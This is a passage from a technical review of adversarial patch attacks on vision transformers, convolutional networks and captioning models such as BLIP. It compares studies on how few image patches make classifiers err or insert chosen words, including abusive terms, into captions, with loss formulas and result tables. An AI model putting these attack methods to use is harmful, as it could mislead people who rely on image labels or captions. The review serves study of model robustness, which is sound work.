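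Even if the map is flat, position may still matter for a particular image, because the map averages over images. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of images at every position. This could happen if 60% of the images are vulnerable everywhere and the rest nowhere, in which case choosing a position doesn't help. It could also happen if each image is vulnerable at a different 60% of the positions, in which case an attacker who tried them all would always succeed.

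The small gains from ranking patches by attention don't settle this either. They show that two simple scores are poor guides to the best patch, but a full search could still find much better ones. For K = 1, attacking every image at each of the 196 positions and counting the images for which every attack fails would settle the question. On current evidence, an attacker on a plain vision transformer gains much more from filling patches better than from ranking them better, but we don't know how much an ideal choice of patches would help.

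### Searching for places and contents together

Several attacks on other models optimise a patch's position and content together. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) adjusts both for each image to produce harder training examples. *Sparse-RS* (2020) tries random changes to either without using gradients. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) optimises both at once, whereas an earlier method alternated between them.

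Random search requires the attacker to know less about the model, but it finds much weaker fillings. When Lovisotto and colleagues ran the patch version of Sparse-RS against ViT-B, the model kept 49.8% robust accuracy, compared with 0.1% under Attention-Fool.

With several patches, the number of possible arrangements grows much faster. Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024), in *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information*, instead start with a perturbation of the whole image and trim it until only the permitted number of patches remains. The attacker sets the number and shape of the patches in advance, and the method searches for their positions and contents.

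Before each trim, the attack optimises all remaining pixels by gradient ascent. It then draws many random masks, each of which keeps only as many pixels as the next stage allows, and measures the loss under each mask. A pixel's score is the average loss over the masks that include it:

$$v_i\approx\text{average of } L\big(f(x+B\odot E),\,y\big)\ \text{over masks } B \text{ with } B_i=1$$

A pixel has a high score if the attack tends to work well when that pixel stays in. To change scattered pixels, the attack keeps those with the highest scores. To change patches, it adds up the pixel scores in each possible patch and selects the patch with the highest total. It then sets the scores of those pixels to zero, so that they don't count again towards an overlapping patch, and selects the next patch.

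The attack trims the perturbation gradually. On a 224 by 224 pixel image with a final budget of 224 pixels, the perturbation shrinks from 50,176 pixels to 32,768, then halves at each stage until it reaches 256, and finally drops to 224. That budget allows 56 patches of 2 by 2 pixels, or 14 of 4 by 4. During optimisation, the attack also switches off pixels at random so that the perturbation doesn't rely on pixels that the next trim may remove. A trimmed pixel can't return during the same run, so the attack restarts several times with fewer and larger cuts.

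Nemcovsky and colleagues describe this as the first method to optimise the locations and contents of several patches simultaneously, but that claim is too broad if it includes models other than classifiers. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019), which attacks models that label every pixel of an image, had already divided a perturbation into non-overlapping patches and added a penalty that favours leaving whole patches unchanged. The strength of the penalty influences how many patches are changed, so their number is also part of the optimisation.

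Tests of the trimming method haven't shown that joint search helps against a plain vision transformer. Nemcovsky and colleagues tested its patch version on two convolutional networks, InceptionV3 and ResNet-50. With patches of 2 by 2 pixels, it did about as well as GreedyFool, the second-best pixel-sparse attack in their comparison, and with 4 by 4 patches it did somewhat worse. They also attacked Swin-B, which lacks global attention, but only with scattered pixels.

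Their patches are also tiny compared with the 256 pixels of an image patch. It would be easy to restrict the method to the model's grid, but its scoring is based on the assumption that success depends mainly on individually important pixels rather than on a group of pixels that work well together. That is doubtful for a vision transformer, because all the pixels of a patch together determine the key that draws attention.

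*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) ranks the image patches by an importance score, replaces the first with random values and optimises those values through repeated queries. If the meaning of the output doesn't change enough, the attack moves to the next patch, until it succeeds or reaches the patch limit. The number of changed patches therefore depends on the image, but their order is fixed in advance, as in the token attack.

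*Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a search over sets. It gives every token a selection weight between 0 and 1, so the choice can be optimised using gradients. The optimisation favours tokens whose manipulation most changes the output of self-attention, with a penalty against simply picking the tokens with the largest vectors. The paper treats random selection as a poor use of a limited budget, whereas ranking had only a small advantage on DeiT. But this attacker changes the tokens directly, without having to find pixels that produce them, so the result may not carry over to changes in the image.

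## How few patches are enough to make a classifier err?

An attacker with full knowledge of a plain 224-pixel vision transformer can make it misclassify most images by changing one patch, nearly all images by changing two, and practically every image by changing three or four. These counts come from white-box, untargeted attacks that compute new patches for each image, align them with the model's patch grid and set no limit on perturbation strength. Most of the attacks date from 2021 and 2022. Results are similar across studies for two or more patches but vary widely for one. On what is probably the same model, one single-patch attack leaves 0.1% robust accuracy and another leaves 59%.

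### Results for one to four patches

Four of the five studies in the table appeared in earlier sections. The fifth, *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers* by Joshi, Akula and colleagues, follows up on the 2021 token attack and tests more models on 10,000 images. It is undated but cites work from 2022.

All results are percentages, and a dash means the study gives no figure for that budget. The rows for Fu and colleagues show attacks that use only the classification loss and rank patches by attention on the transformers and by gradient on the convolutional networks. The rows for Lovisotto and colleagues give the lowest result for each model with one patch in the top left corner.

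| Study | Model | Images | Measure | No attack | 1 patch | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 2021 | DeiT-small | 19,600 | Fooling rate | 0 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Gu and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-50 | 19,600 | Fooling rate | 0 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 77.1 | 87.2 |
| Joshi and colleagues, 2021 | ViT, 224 pixels | 300 | Robust accuracy | 88.70 | 13.62 | 0.9 | – | – |
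| Joshi and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-50 | 300 | Robust accuracy | 85.38 | 19.9 | 4.65 | – | – |
| Joshi and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-101 | 300 | Robust accuracy | 85.71 | 49.50 | 32.22 | – | – |
| Fu and colleagues, 2022 | DeiT-small | 2,500 | Robust accuracy | 79.53 | 6.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fu and colleagues, 2022 | DeiT-B | 2,500 | Robust accuracy | 81.90 | 22.12 | 1.32 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
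| Fu and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet-50 | 2,500 | Robust accuracy | 76.15 | 24.00 | 6.65 | 2.56 | 1.04 |
| Fu and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet-152 | 2,500 | Robust accuracy | 78.31 | 22.64 | 7.41 | 2.64 | 1.28 |
| Lovisotto and colleagues, 2022 | ViT-B | 1,000 | Robust accuracy | 85.0 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Lovisotto and colleagues, 2022 | DeiT-B | 1,000 | Robust accuracy | 82.0 | 13.1 | – | – | – |
| Lovisotto and colleagues, 2022 | ViT-B, 384 pixels | 1,000 | Robust accuracy | 86.4 | 1.9 | – | – | – |
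| Lovisotto and colleagues, 2022 | DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 1,000 | Robust accuracy | 82.0 | 39.8 | – | – | – |
| Lovisotto and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | Robust accuracy | 80.6 | 49.0 | – | – | – |
| Joshi and colleagues, follow-up | ViT, 224 pixels | 10,000 | Robust accuracy | 85.03 | 59.46 | – | – | – |
| Joshi and colleagues, follow-up | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | Robust accuracy | 80.10 | 38.33 | – | – | – |

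In the 2021 study, attacking five patches reduced every transformer's accuracy to 0% on the 300 test images. ResNet-101 was the most resistant. Its accuracy was 8.64% with five patches and 1.66% with ten, and it classified only one image correctly with twenty.

These results also show how many patches an average image requires. Let S(K) be the share of originally correct images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack with K patches. If an image that fails under K patches also fails under any larger number, the average of the smallest sufficient budgets is

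$$\bar K=S(0)+S(1)+S(2)+\dots$$

Fooling rates can be used to estimate the average number of patches an attack needs, since every image needs at least one patch, each image still classified correctly after one patch needs at least one more, and so on. For DeiT-small, the average is 1.4 patches with the attack of Gu and colleagues and 1.1 with the stronger attack of Fu and colleagues. The stronger attack needs 1.3 patches for DeiT-B. ResNet-50 requires at least 2.5 patches with Gu and colleagues' attack but only about 1.5 with Fu and colleagues', so the choice of attack matters about as much as the type of network.

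### Two patches do more than two separate attempts

On Gu and colleagues' DeiT-small, attacking one patch fails on 38.5% of images. If each patch were an independent attempt with that failure rate, attacking two patches would fail on 14.8% of images (0.385²) and attacking three would fail on 5.7%. The table compares these predictions with the shares of images that actually survived. The predictions are calculated from the published fooling rates, and Gu and colleagues didn't make them.

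| Share of images still correct (%) | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small, measured | 38.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-small, if patches acted independently | 38.5 | 14.8 | 5.7 |
| ResNet-50, measured | 69.4 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| ResNet-50, if patches acted independently | 69.4 | 48.2 | 33.4 |

On DeiT-small, the number of images still classified correctly after an attack on two patches is less than a third of the predicted number. The effect is much weaker on ResNet-50.

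Differences between images can't explain this, because they push survival up. If image i survives one patch with probability s_i, and patches act independently on each image, the share that survives two patches is

$$\overline{s^2}=\bar s^{\,2}+\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

The variance is never negative. In an extreme case, any patch causes an error on half the images and no patch causes one on the other half. Then 50% of images survive two patches, just as 50% survive one, although the simple calculation predicts 25% for two. Because real images differ in difficulty, the table probably understates how much the patches strengthen each other's effect.

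The likely reason is that the patches' effects add up, while the label changes only at a threshold. Suppose the correct class leads by ten points and each of two patches can reduce that lead by at most six. Neither patch alone can change the label, but both together can. This requires no special interaction inside the model. Attention might strengthen the effect, for instance if the two patches capture different heads, but none of these studies tested that.

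Fu and colleagues' results show the same pattern when they choose the patches at random. On DeiT-B, about 30% of the originally correct images are still classified correctly after an attack on one patch, and 2.7% after an attack on two. If the patches' effects were independent, the second figure would be 9.1%. On ResNet-50, 12.7% are still classified correctly after an attack on two patches, compared with 17.2% if the effects were independent.

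Ranking the patches hides part of the effect, because the attacker uses the best patch first and each further patch is weaker on its own. With two gradient-ranked patches, survival on ResNet-50 is 8.7%, close to the 9.9% predicted if the patches acted independently. On the ResNet-101 of Joshi and colleagues, survival is 37.6%, above the predicted 33.4%.

### Why the figures for one patch disagree

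Robust accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a stronger attack may exist. So when two studies test the same model under the same rules, the lower figure is closer to the true value.

This matters most for the follow-up study, in which Joshi and colleagues report that a 224-pixel ViT keeps 59.46% accuracy with one changed patch. Lovisotto and colleagues reduced a ViT-B's accuracy to 0.1%. Both groups took their models from the same public library, and the models' clean accuracies are 85.03% and 85.0%, so they are probably identical. If they are, the 59.46% mostly reflects a weak attack. That figure is also hard to reconcile with a 2021 result in which much the same method reduced a ViT's accuracy to 13.62%, although that ViT may have been a different trained version.

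The attention-based loss of Fu and colleagues reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 18.95% in their own tests, but only to 52.9% when Lovisotto and colleagues used it. The model had almost the same clean accuracy in both studies, and both attacks ran for 250 steps. Lovisotto and colleagues fixed the patch in a corner, but position explains little of the gap, because choosing it at random weakened Fu and colleagues' attack on this model by only 2.6 points. Chance could account for about three points in a sample of 1,000 images.

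Most of the 34-point gap therefore probably comes from the optimisation. Fu and colleagues used Adam, which adapts the step for each pixel to its earlier gradients, whereas Lovisotto and colleagues changed every pixel value by the same amount per step. They may also have left out the correction for conflicting gradients, which could explain part of the gap.

A longer attack doesn't necessarily fool the model more often. Gu and colleagues ran theirs for 10,000 steps, forty times as many as Fu and colleagues, but fooled DeiT-small on only 61.5% of images. Fu and colleagues' result, converted to a fooling rate, is 92.1%. Gu and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and used a fixed step size, either of which may explain some of the gap.

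Training changes the result even when the architecture stays the same, as the gap between ViT-B and DeiT-B shows. Gu and colleagues found a similar effect in ResNet-18, a convolutional network that they trained on very small images. The fooling rate for one patch was 51.3% or 71.1%, depending on which normalisation techniques they used in training, although the clean accuracies were nearly the same (93.6% and 93.8%).

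Higher resolution can also make a model harder to fool. With one patch, DeiT-B keeps 39.8% accuracy at 384 pixels, three times as much as at 224 pixels, while ViT-B gains hardly any protection from the higher resolution. If the patch drew nearly all the attention on DeiT-B, the larger number of tokens shouldn't matter much, since a slightly higher attention score would be enough to offset it. The patch apparently draws less than that, and the clean patches still contribute a good deal to the answer.

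The protection also disappears if the attacker may change the same share of the image. When Joshi and colleagues allowed three changed patches on their 384-pixel ViT, it kept 1.33% robust accuracy, compared with 13.62% for the 224-pixel version with one changed patch. With 300 images, the sampling error on the second figure is about four percentage points in either direction, too little to explain the twelve-point gap. Three patches together evidently reduce accuracy more than one patch covering the same share of the image.

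### Forcing a particular wrong label

An untargeted attack can aim for whichever of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes is closest, while a targeted attack must make one given class score higher than all the others.

Gu and colleagues chose a random target class for each image and again changed one patch:

| Model | Any wrong label (%) | Chosen label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3 | 32.3 |
| DeiT-small | 61.5 | 24.9 |
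| ResNet-18 | 39.4 | 15.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 7.4 |

The rate falls by about half on DeiT-tiny and by three quarters on ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues call both results fooling rates and don't say whether the second column includes wrong labels other than the target. If it does, the classifier outputs the target less often than that column shows.

A stronger optimiser narrows the gap on some models. Lovisotto and colleagues used ImageNet's first class as the target for every image and measured how often one corner patch produced that label. With momentum, the attack success rate was 100% on DeiT-tiny, 75.2% on DeiT-B, 42.7% on ViT-B and 38.9% on ResNet-50. Adding an attention term changed these rates by at most two percentage points.

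Surprisingly, ViT-B is easier than DeiT-B to make misclassify an image, but harder to push towards the target label. Lovisotto and colleagues caution that the single target class may have properties that favour the attack on certain models. Both studies give targeted results for only one patch, so they don't show how many patches a reliable targeted attack on a classifier needs.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

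Early whole-image studies, including 2021 work by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, Aldahdooh and colleagues, and Shao and colleagues, found transformers more robust. Fu and colleagues confirmed this before turning to single patches. When they changed every pixel by at most 0.001, where 1 is the full range from black to white, DeiT-small kept 53.70% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 35.00%. With a limit of 0.005, the figures fell to 2.91% and 0.18%, so the transformer's advantage is useful only against very faint perturbations.

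Under attacks on one to four patches, the order usually reverses, and transformers are easier to fool than convolutional networks. The comparison by Gu and colleagues is the fairest because it matches model sizes and training. In it, one patch fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50. Successful attacks also took fewer steps on the transformers, with an average of 65 on DeiT-tiny compared with 342 on ResNet-18, and 294 on DeiT-small compared with 455 on ResNet-50.

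The results of Fu and colleagues are less uniform. With one patch, DeiT-small does much worse than ResNet-50, but DeiT-B and ResNet-152 are nearly tied at 22.12% and 22.64% accuracy, a difference of 13 images. DeiT-B falls behind only with a second patch, at 1.32% compared with 7.41% for ResNet-152. In the 2021 test by Joshi and colleagues, the one-patch results for ViT and ResNet-50 are also too close to separate clearly with 300 images. ResNet-101 has a much larger lead in that test, which shows that convolutional networks also differ from one another.

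Lovisotto and colleagues found every transformer in their comparison less robust than ResNet-50, but they placed the patch in a corner, which favoured the convolutional network. With the patch in the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy under attack dropped from 49.0% to 31.1%. That is still well above ViT-B and DeiT-B at 224 pixels, but below the 384-pixel DeiT-B, which kept 42.3% under the strongest central attack. The comparison with the 384-pixel model favours the transformer, because the patch covers a third as much of the larger image.

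Only the follow-up study's results clearly favor some plain transformers over ResNet-50. In it, Joshi and colleagues measured 38.33% for ResNet-50, 44.87% for the base-size DeiT3 (a later version of DeiT) and 59.46% for ViT. These figures are poor evidence that the transformers are more robust, because another attack did much better on what is probably the same ViT.

On balance, plain transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks of similar size when an attacker fully controls a few patches, most clearly with two or three. But the difference is modest in absolute terms. In tests by Fu and colleagues, four patches reduced every convolutional network's accuracy to 1.3% or less.

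### Adversarial training raises the count slightly

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed images with their correct labels. Fu and colleagues tested whether it also helps against patches. They trained DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 on images that were faintly perturbed all over, by up to 4/255 per pixel, and then attacked both models with Patch-Fool.

| Model | Adversarial training | No attack | 1 patch | 2 | 3 | 4 |
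|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | No | 72.02 | 4.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeiT-tiny | Yes | 66.35 | 22.48 | 6.25 | 2.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 60.13 | 23.48 | 11.58 | 6.09 | 2.69 |

The training lowered DeiT-tiny's clean accuracy by almost six points but raised its robust accuracy under one patch from 4.01% to 22.48%. The attacker then needed two patches to bring accuracy down to about where one patch had brought it before. The gain was far larger against faint whole-image perturbations of 2/255, the kind the model trained on, where robust accuracy rose from 0.08% to 41.83%. Training with a limit of 2/255 instead of 4/255 gave slightly less protection against patches, with 19.75% robust accuracy under one patch.

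After adversarial training, the patches also seem to reinforce each other less. About 34% of the images that DeiT-tiny originally classified correctly are still classified correctly after an attack on one patch. If the patches acted independently, 11.5% would remain correct after two patches and 3.9% after three. The measured shares are 9.4% and 4.0%. Images may now differ more in how hard they are to attack, which would hide some of the reinforcement between patches.

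After both models have had this training, ResNet-18 is barely more robust than DeiT-tiny to attacks that change one patch, but it keeps a lead when they change two or more. Its clean accuracy also falls by almost twelve points, so it compares better if we count only the images that each model classified correctly before the attack.

### Newer image encoders

The follow-up study by Joshi and colleagues includes some later models. With one changed patch, they report 67.58% robust accuracy for the large BEiT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and 73.43% for the large Swin. The best convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2-Huge, had 73.28%, even though the attacker could change a 24-by-24-pixel square to compensate for the network's larger input.

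They suggest that BEiT and Swin depend less on any single patch, BEiT because of its training and Swin because its attention windows shift between layers. To test the explanation for Swin, they trained it with window shifts of zero, one, two and three. Under an attack with squares of 16 by 16 pixels, these versions kept 33.52%, 36.18%, 42.49% and 38.07%, respectively. Shifting therefore seems to help, but a larger shift isn't always better. The high figures for the ready-made models call for more caution, because the attack used on them missed most of ViT's weakness and may have missed theirs as well.

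Joshi and colleagues also attacked CLIP, which learns to match images with text and can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. They found it vulnerable even to attacks that change a single patch. Versions trained further on labelled images resisted attacks on a few patches better, but their accuracy under attack fell to nearly zero when more than four patches were changed.

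CLIP is the closest of these models to the encoders in recent vision-language systems. None of the five studies covers DINOv2 or DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, or SigLIP, which learns from images and text much as CLIP does. These encoders are trained quite differently from ViT-B and DeiT-B, whose results differed greatly because of training alone. The counts from 2021 and 2022 may therefore not apply to the newer encoders, but they are a reason to test those encoders with one to four patches.

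## How few patches are enough to dictate a generated caption?

*CaptionFool*, Parekh's March 2026 preprint, reports that changing seven image patches can make the captioning model BLIP include a chosen word in its description of almost any photograph. The patches have the same positions and contents every time. They cover only 1.2% of the image, but changing one or two patches is enough to make a classifier err on most images. Parekh's attack has a harder task because the same change must work on every image and produce one particular output. Parekh claims the attack can generate arbitrary captions, but the evidence mainly shows that it can insert a word.

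### One filling for every photograph

The attacker has full access to BLIP, about 20 photographs from Flickr, and a target sentence of the form "a picture of a [term]". CaptionFool extends Patch-Fool, Fu and colleagues' single-image attack, by searching for one set of patch positions and one set of patch contents that work on all the photographs.

To choose the positions, the attacker ranks each photograph's patches by the attention they receive in one layer of BLIP's image encoder, as in Patch-Fool. Parekh lists this as layer 4. If the code counts from zero, that is the fifth layer, which is Patch-Fool's default. With a budget of K patches, the attacker lists the K most attended patches in each photograph and keeps the K positions that appear in the most lists.

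With this vote, a larger budget may drop a patch that a smaller budget includes. Suppose patch A ranks first on two of five photographs but misses the top two on the other three, and no other patch ranks first more than once. With K = 1, the vote selects A. With K = 2, it selects patches B and C instead if each is in the top two on at least three photographs.

The attacker then fixes the positions and adjusts the filling E to lower the loss of BLIP's text decoder on the target sentence:

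$$L_{\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log p\big(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\;x_i+m_S\odot E\big)$$

The sum runs over the n photographs x_i and the words w_t of the target sentence. The mask m_S again limits the change to the chosen patches. The loss is low when BLIP gives each target word a high probability given the target words before it.

The attacker only has to force the last word or two of the target sentence. Li and colleagues put "a picture of" in front of every caption when they fine-tuned BLIP for captioning, so the model is likely to generate those words anyway.

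As in Patch-Fool, a second term rewards attention to the attacked patches, here in the first six layers. Parekh gives it a weight of 0.005 and runs the optimisation for 150 steps. Parekh takes a weighted average of the two gradients, without the correction for conflicts that Patch-Fool needed on DeiT-B. The small weight may make that correction unnecessary on BLIP. Parekh's result tables include no run without the attention term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

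The changed patches are probably easy to see. Parekh uses the optimiser Adam with a learning rate of 0.8, so the first step moves each colour value by about 0.8. That is a fifth or more of the range from black to white, depending on how the code scales colours. Parekh keeps the change within "required limits" but doesn't give their values. In *One Patch to Rule Them All*, a web article about the attack, Parekh writes that the altered images look identical to the human eye. That is hard to reconcile with steps of this size, although the attack leaves 98.8% of the image unchanged.

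### Results on 50 unseen photographs

Parekh tested the attack on 50 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions. The table lists the attack success rate in per cent for each of the eleven ordinary words, ordered by the rate with three patches.

| Target word | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| bottle | 80 | 80 | 98 |
| balloon | 78 | 88 | 92 |
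| pillow | 76 | 86 | 98 |
| mat | 68 | 88 | 98 |
| cake | 62 | 92 | 100 |
| embonpoint | 34 | 96 | 94 |
| eschew | 34 | 62 | 94 |
| dough | 24 | 80 | 86 |
| colonel | 22 | 74 | 94 |
| bulbs | 14 | 80 | 90 |
| wires | 10 | 86 | 94 |
| Mean stated by Parekh | 52 | 84 | 94 |
| Mean of the eleven rows | 46 | 83 | 94 |

The stated mean for three patches is six points higher than the mean of the results for the listed words. It may include a word missing from the list, or it may be an error. The means for five and seven patches are right to within about a point, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main result, but it makes three patches look more effective than they were. Parekh also tested 17 abusive terms, with similar results. The abstract gives an overall success rate of 94–96% with seven patches, although the listed results for the three groups of terms average 93–95%.

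With three patches, the mean success rate is a poor guide to the rate for any single word. The attack put "balloon" in 39 of 50 captions but "wires" in only five. The 95% confidence intervals, about 65–87% and 4–21%, are far apart, so the choice of test images can't explain the gap.

Grammar may explain part of the difference between words. "Balloon", "bottle", "cake", "colonel", "mat" and "pillow" fit after "a picture of a", and they average 64% with three patches. The other five average 23%. They don't fit because they are plurals ("bulbs", "wires"), a verb ("eschew") or nouns that rarely follow "a" ("dough", "embonpoint"). The decoder may have learned that such words are unlikely there, so the patches need a stronger influence to produce them. With five patches the gap nearly disappears, and the averages are 85% and 81%. But most of the words that fit also name objects that often appear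 in photographs, and "colonel", which fits but is less common in captions, reached only 22%. Eleven words are too few to separate the effect of grammar from that of familiarity.

With seven patches, success varies only from 86% to 100% across words, and chance could account for most of that variation because each word has only 50 test images. A result of 94% means 47 successes, with a 95% interval of roughly 84–98%. This interval covers only the variation from the choice of test images. Results could also change if Parekh repeated the optimisation from another random start, but the table gives only one figure per word and budget, so we can't tell by how much.

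For three of the 28 terms, success was slightly lower with seven patches than with five. "Embonpoint", for example, fell from 48 images to 47. An ideal attacker would never do worse on average with more patches, because they could leave the extra ones unchanged. The drops are one or two images and may be due to chance, but the method could also cause them. The vote may discard a useful position, and the optimisation can overfit the 5,376 colour values in seven patches to 20 photographs.

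### A chosen word or a chosen caption?

Neither the abstract nor the result tables define success. One of Parekh's example captions for the target "bottle" describes a motorcyclist with a bottle. This caption would count as a success if the word only had to appear somewhere in it, but not if it had to match the target sentence exactly. The looser rule seems more likely to be behind the 98% success rate for "bottle".

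The difference between the two goals is almost as old as attacks on captioning models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, described separate methods for forcing an exact caption and for forcing keywords. Let z_t(w) be the score that the decoder gives word w at position t. The margin by which w loses to its strongest competitor is

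$$d_t(w)=\max_{u\neq w} z_t(u)-z_t(w)$$

and it is negative when w wins. For a target caption w_1, w_2, … and for a set of keywords K_1, K_2, …, the losses are essentially

$$L_{\text{caption}}=\sum_t \max\{-\epsilon,\,d_t(w_t)\},\qquad L_{\text{keywords}}=\sum_j \min_t \max\{-\epsilon,\,d_t(K_j)\}$$

The constant ε stops the optimiser from working further on a word whose score is already clearly the highest. The caption loss is lowest only if the target word scores highest at every position. The keyword loss requires each keyword to score highest at any one position and doesn't constrain the other words. With one keyword, the other nine words of a ten-word caption can still describe the photograph correctly.

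CaptionFool optimises a caption-type loss, but its results seem to measure whether keywords appear in the generated caption. When BLIP writes a caption, it continues from its own earlier words, not those of the target sentence. If it starts with "a man on a motorcycle", it has already departed from the target sentence, but the patches may still make it write "bottle" later.

Parekh's web article gives much stronger examples of the attack's effect, such as a dog that becomes "a man holding a gun". The ordinary words in the results come nowhere near testing whether the attack can do this. The difference matters because replacing the caption hides the whole scene from a blind user, whereas adding a false bottle to an otherwise accurate caption misleads them about one object. To support the stronger claim, Parekh would have to report how often the caption matches the target sentence exactly and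 how often it still mentions what the photograph shows.

A keyword count also needs a baseline, because BLIP might have used some target words before the attack. COCO, for example, contains many pictures of cakes and bottles. *InfraPatch* (2026), a study of patch attacks on models adapted to infrared images, avoids this problem by counting only cases in which the clean image did not already produce the target. CaptionFool lacks this baseline, but that can't explain all of its success. BLIP would hardly ever write "eschew" or "embonpoint" about an ordinary photograph, and seven patches put each word in 94% of captions.

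### Earlier attacks on captions

Chen and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who can change the whole image can dictate a whole caption. They attacked Show-and-Tell, which has a convolutional image encoder and a recurrent decoder that writes the caption word by word. For each of 1,000 COCO images, they picked a caption from another image and computed a faint change to the whole image to make the model produce that caption. The attack succeeded in 95.8% of cases, and their keyword attack succeeded even more often.

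Kwon and Kim (2022), in the later *Restricted‐Area Adversarial Example Attack for Image Captioning Model*, added a small amount of noise to only one part of an image and made a model with a recurrent decoder misinterpret the image. This attack limits both the area and the strength of the perturbation, whereas CaptionFool limits the area but probably makes strong changes within it.

The closest predecessor of CaptionFool is *CAPatch* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). It optimised printable squares to make captioning models output a whole target sentence for any image, and tested them on three older models with recurrent decoders. The table shows the success rates in per cent for the target "A bird is flying over a body of water" on images of 600 by 600 pixels.

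| Square, in pixels | Share of image | Show-Attend-and-Tell | Att2in | Up-Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 by 100 | 2.8% | 25.4 | 50.9 | 16.2 |
| 150 by 150 | 6.25% | 87.8 | 90.2 | 72.5 |
| 200 by 200 | 11.1% | 98.8 | 99.0 | 89.1 |

Success also depends on the target sentence. With the 150-pixel square, success rates across six target sentences and three models ranged from 41.7% to 98.4%, with an average of 80.1%. A version printed on paper and worn on the chest also worked in most video frames.

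Zhang and colleagues optimise each square for one target sentence, but they define the attack's goal as a completely irrelevant caption and give no exact matching rule. Some of the successes in these figures may therefore be irrelevant captions other than the target. Even so, producing an irrelevant caption is a stricter goal than inserting a word, because the original content has to disappear.

Their preliminary experiment shows how different the two goals can be. They optimised squares only to make the image encoder detect a bus or a bird, not to produce any text, and placed them on 1,000 images. The word "bus" then appeared in 40.4% of captions and "bird" in 32.1%, but words for people disappeared in only about 11%. One caption read "A horse is eating a large bird in the grass". As with the motorcyclist and the bottle, the attack added an object but left the horse in the caption.

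CaptionFool changes about a fifth of the area that the 150-pixel square covers, but this doesn't show that transformers are five times easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues targeted sentences of eight to ten words and let the square appear anywhere in the image. They also trained it to work despite changes in size, angle and lighting. Parekh's patches have fixed positions on the model's grid and apparently only need to produce a word.

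### Why a caption takes more patches than a label

CaptionFool uses seven patches, while one or two can mislead a classifier. Part of this difference arises because CaptionFool forces an output chosen in advance, rather than because that output is text. Even for classifiers, the one-patch results show that forcing a chosen label is much harder than causing any error.

A universal attack must also work on photographs the attacker has never seen. An attacker who targets a single image can choose patches that matter in that image and make the change just strong enough to outweigh its content. A universal attacker has to choose the positions in advance and outweigh the content of any image. In Zhang and colleagues' results on Att2in, a square covering 4% of the image succeeded on 87.5% of photographs when the largest object filled less than a tenth of the picture, but on only 42.9% when it filled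 more than nine tenths.

Universal attacks are also less effective than attacks on single images when the target is a newer model. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* compares the two on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. The universal version needed more queries and more patches, and was less successful with the same number of patches, because the sensitive regions differ from image to image.

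Zhang and colleagues also trained a universal version of Chen and colleagues' attack. It produced no successful whole-caption attacks on any of their three models, although the original had reached 95.8% with a separate change for each image. This gap probably overstates how much success is lost by using one change for every image, since Zhang and colleagues were testing a competitor's method in a setting it wasn't designed for.

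Dictating a whole sentence is harder because one set of patches has to produce different words at different steps. If each word came out right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-word caption would be entirely correct only about 60% of the time. In practice, each word depends on the ones before it. Once a caption begins "A bird is flying", the language patterns the decoder has learned may make the remaining target words more likely, but one wrong word can also change the words that follow.

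Drawing more attention to the patches doesn't solve this. When their square drew too much attention, Zhang and colleagues got the caption "A bird is flying over a bird", because the same region dominated both nouns. So they rewarded attention only for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and capped the reward. Attacks on classifiers don't have this problem, because the attacker wants the patch to dominate the output with a single message.

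Parekh's web article gives a different reason, that a captioning model has exponentially more possible outputs than a classifier has labels. Chen and colleagues make a similar point. But the number of possible captions matters little if the attacker needs only one word. The decoder chooses each word from a fixed vocabulary, much as a classifier chooses a label, and a keyword attack has several chances per caption to insert its word. For word insertion, requiring a fixed target and a universal change probably explains more of the extra patches than the fact that the output is text. Testing this would require single-image and universal attacks on the same BLIP model, each with free and fixed targets, but Parekh's tables contain only the universal attack with a fixed target.

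### One model and no replication

CaptionFool reports results only for BLIP, a 2022 model. Parekh lists the attack's need for access to the model's attention layers as a limitation. Defences, attacks without such access and tests on newer models, including BLIP-2, are left to future work.

No independent team seems to have replicated the attack. *InfraPatch* comes closest, using a single grey patch to put a target concept into BLIP-2's captions of infrared images. However, it used different images and a different attack, and its nominal limit on patch area was 5% of the image, about four times the area of Parekh's seven patches. It therefore supports the general idea that changing a small part of an image can control the caption, but not the specific count of seven.

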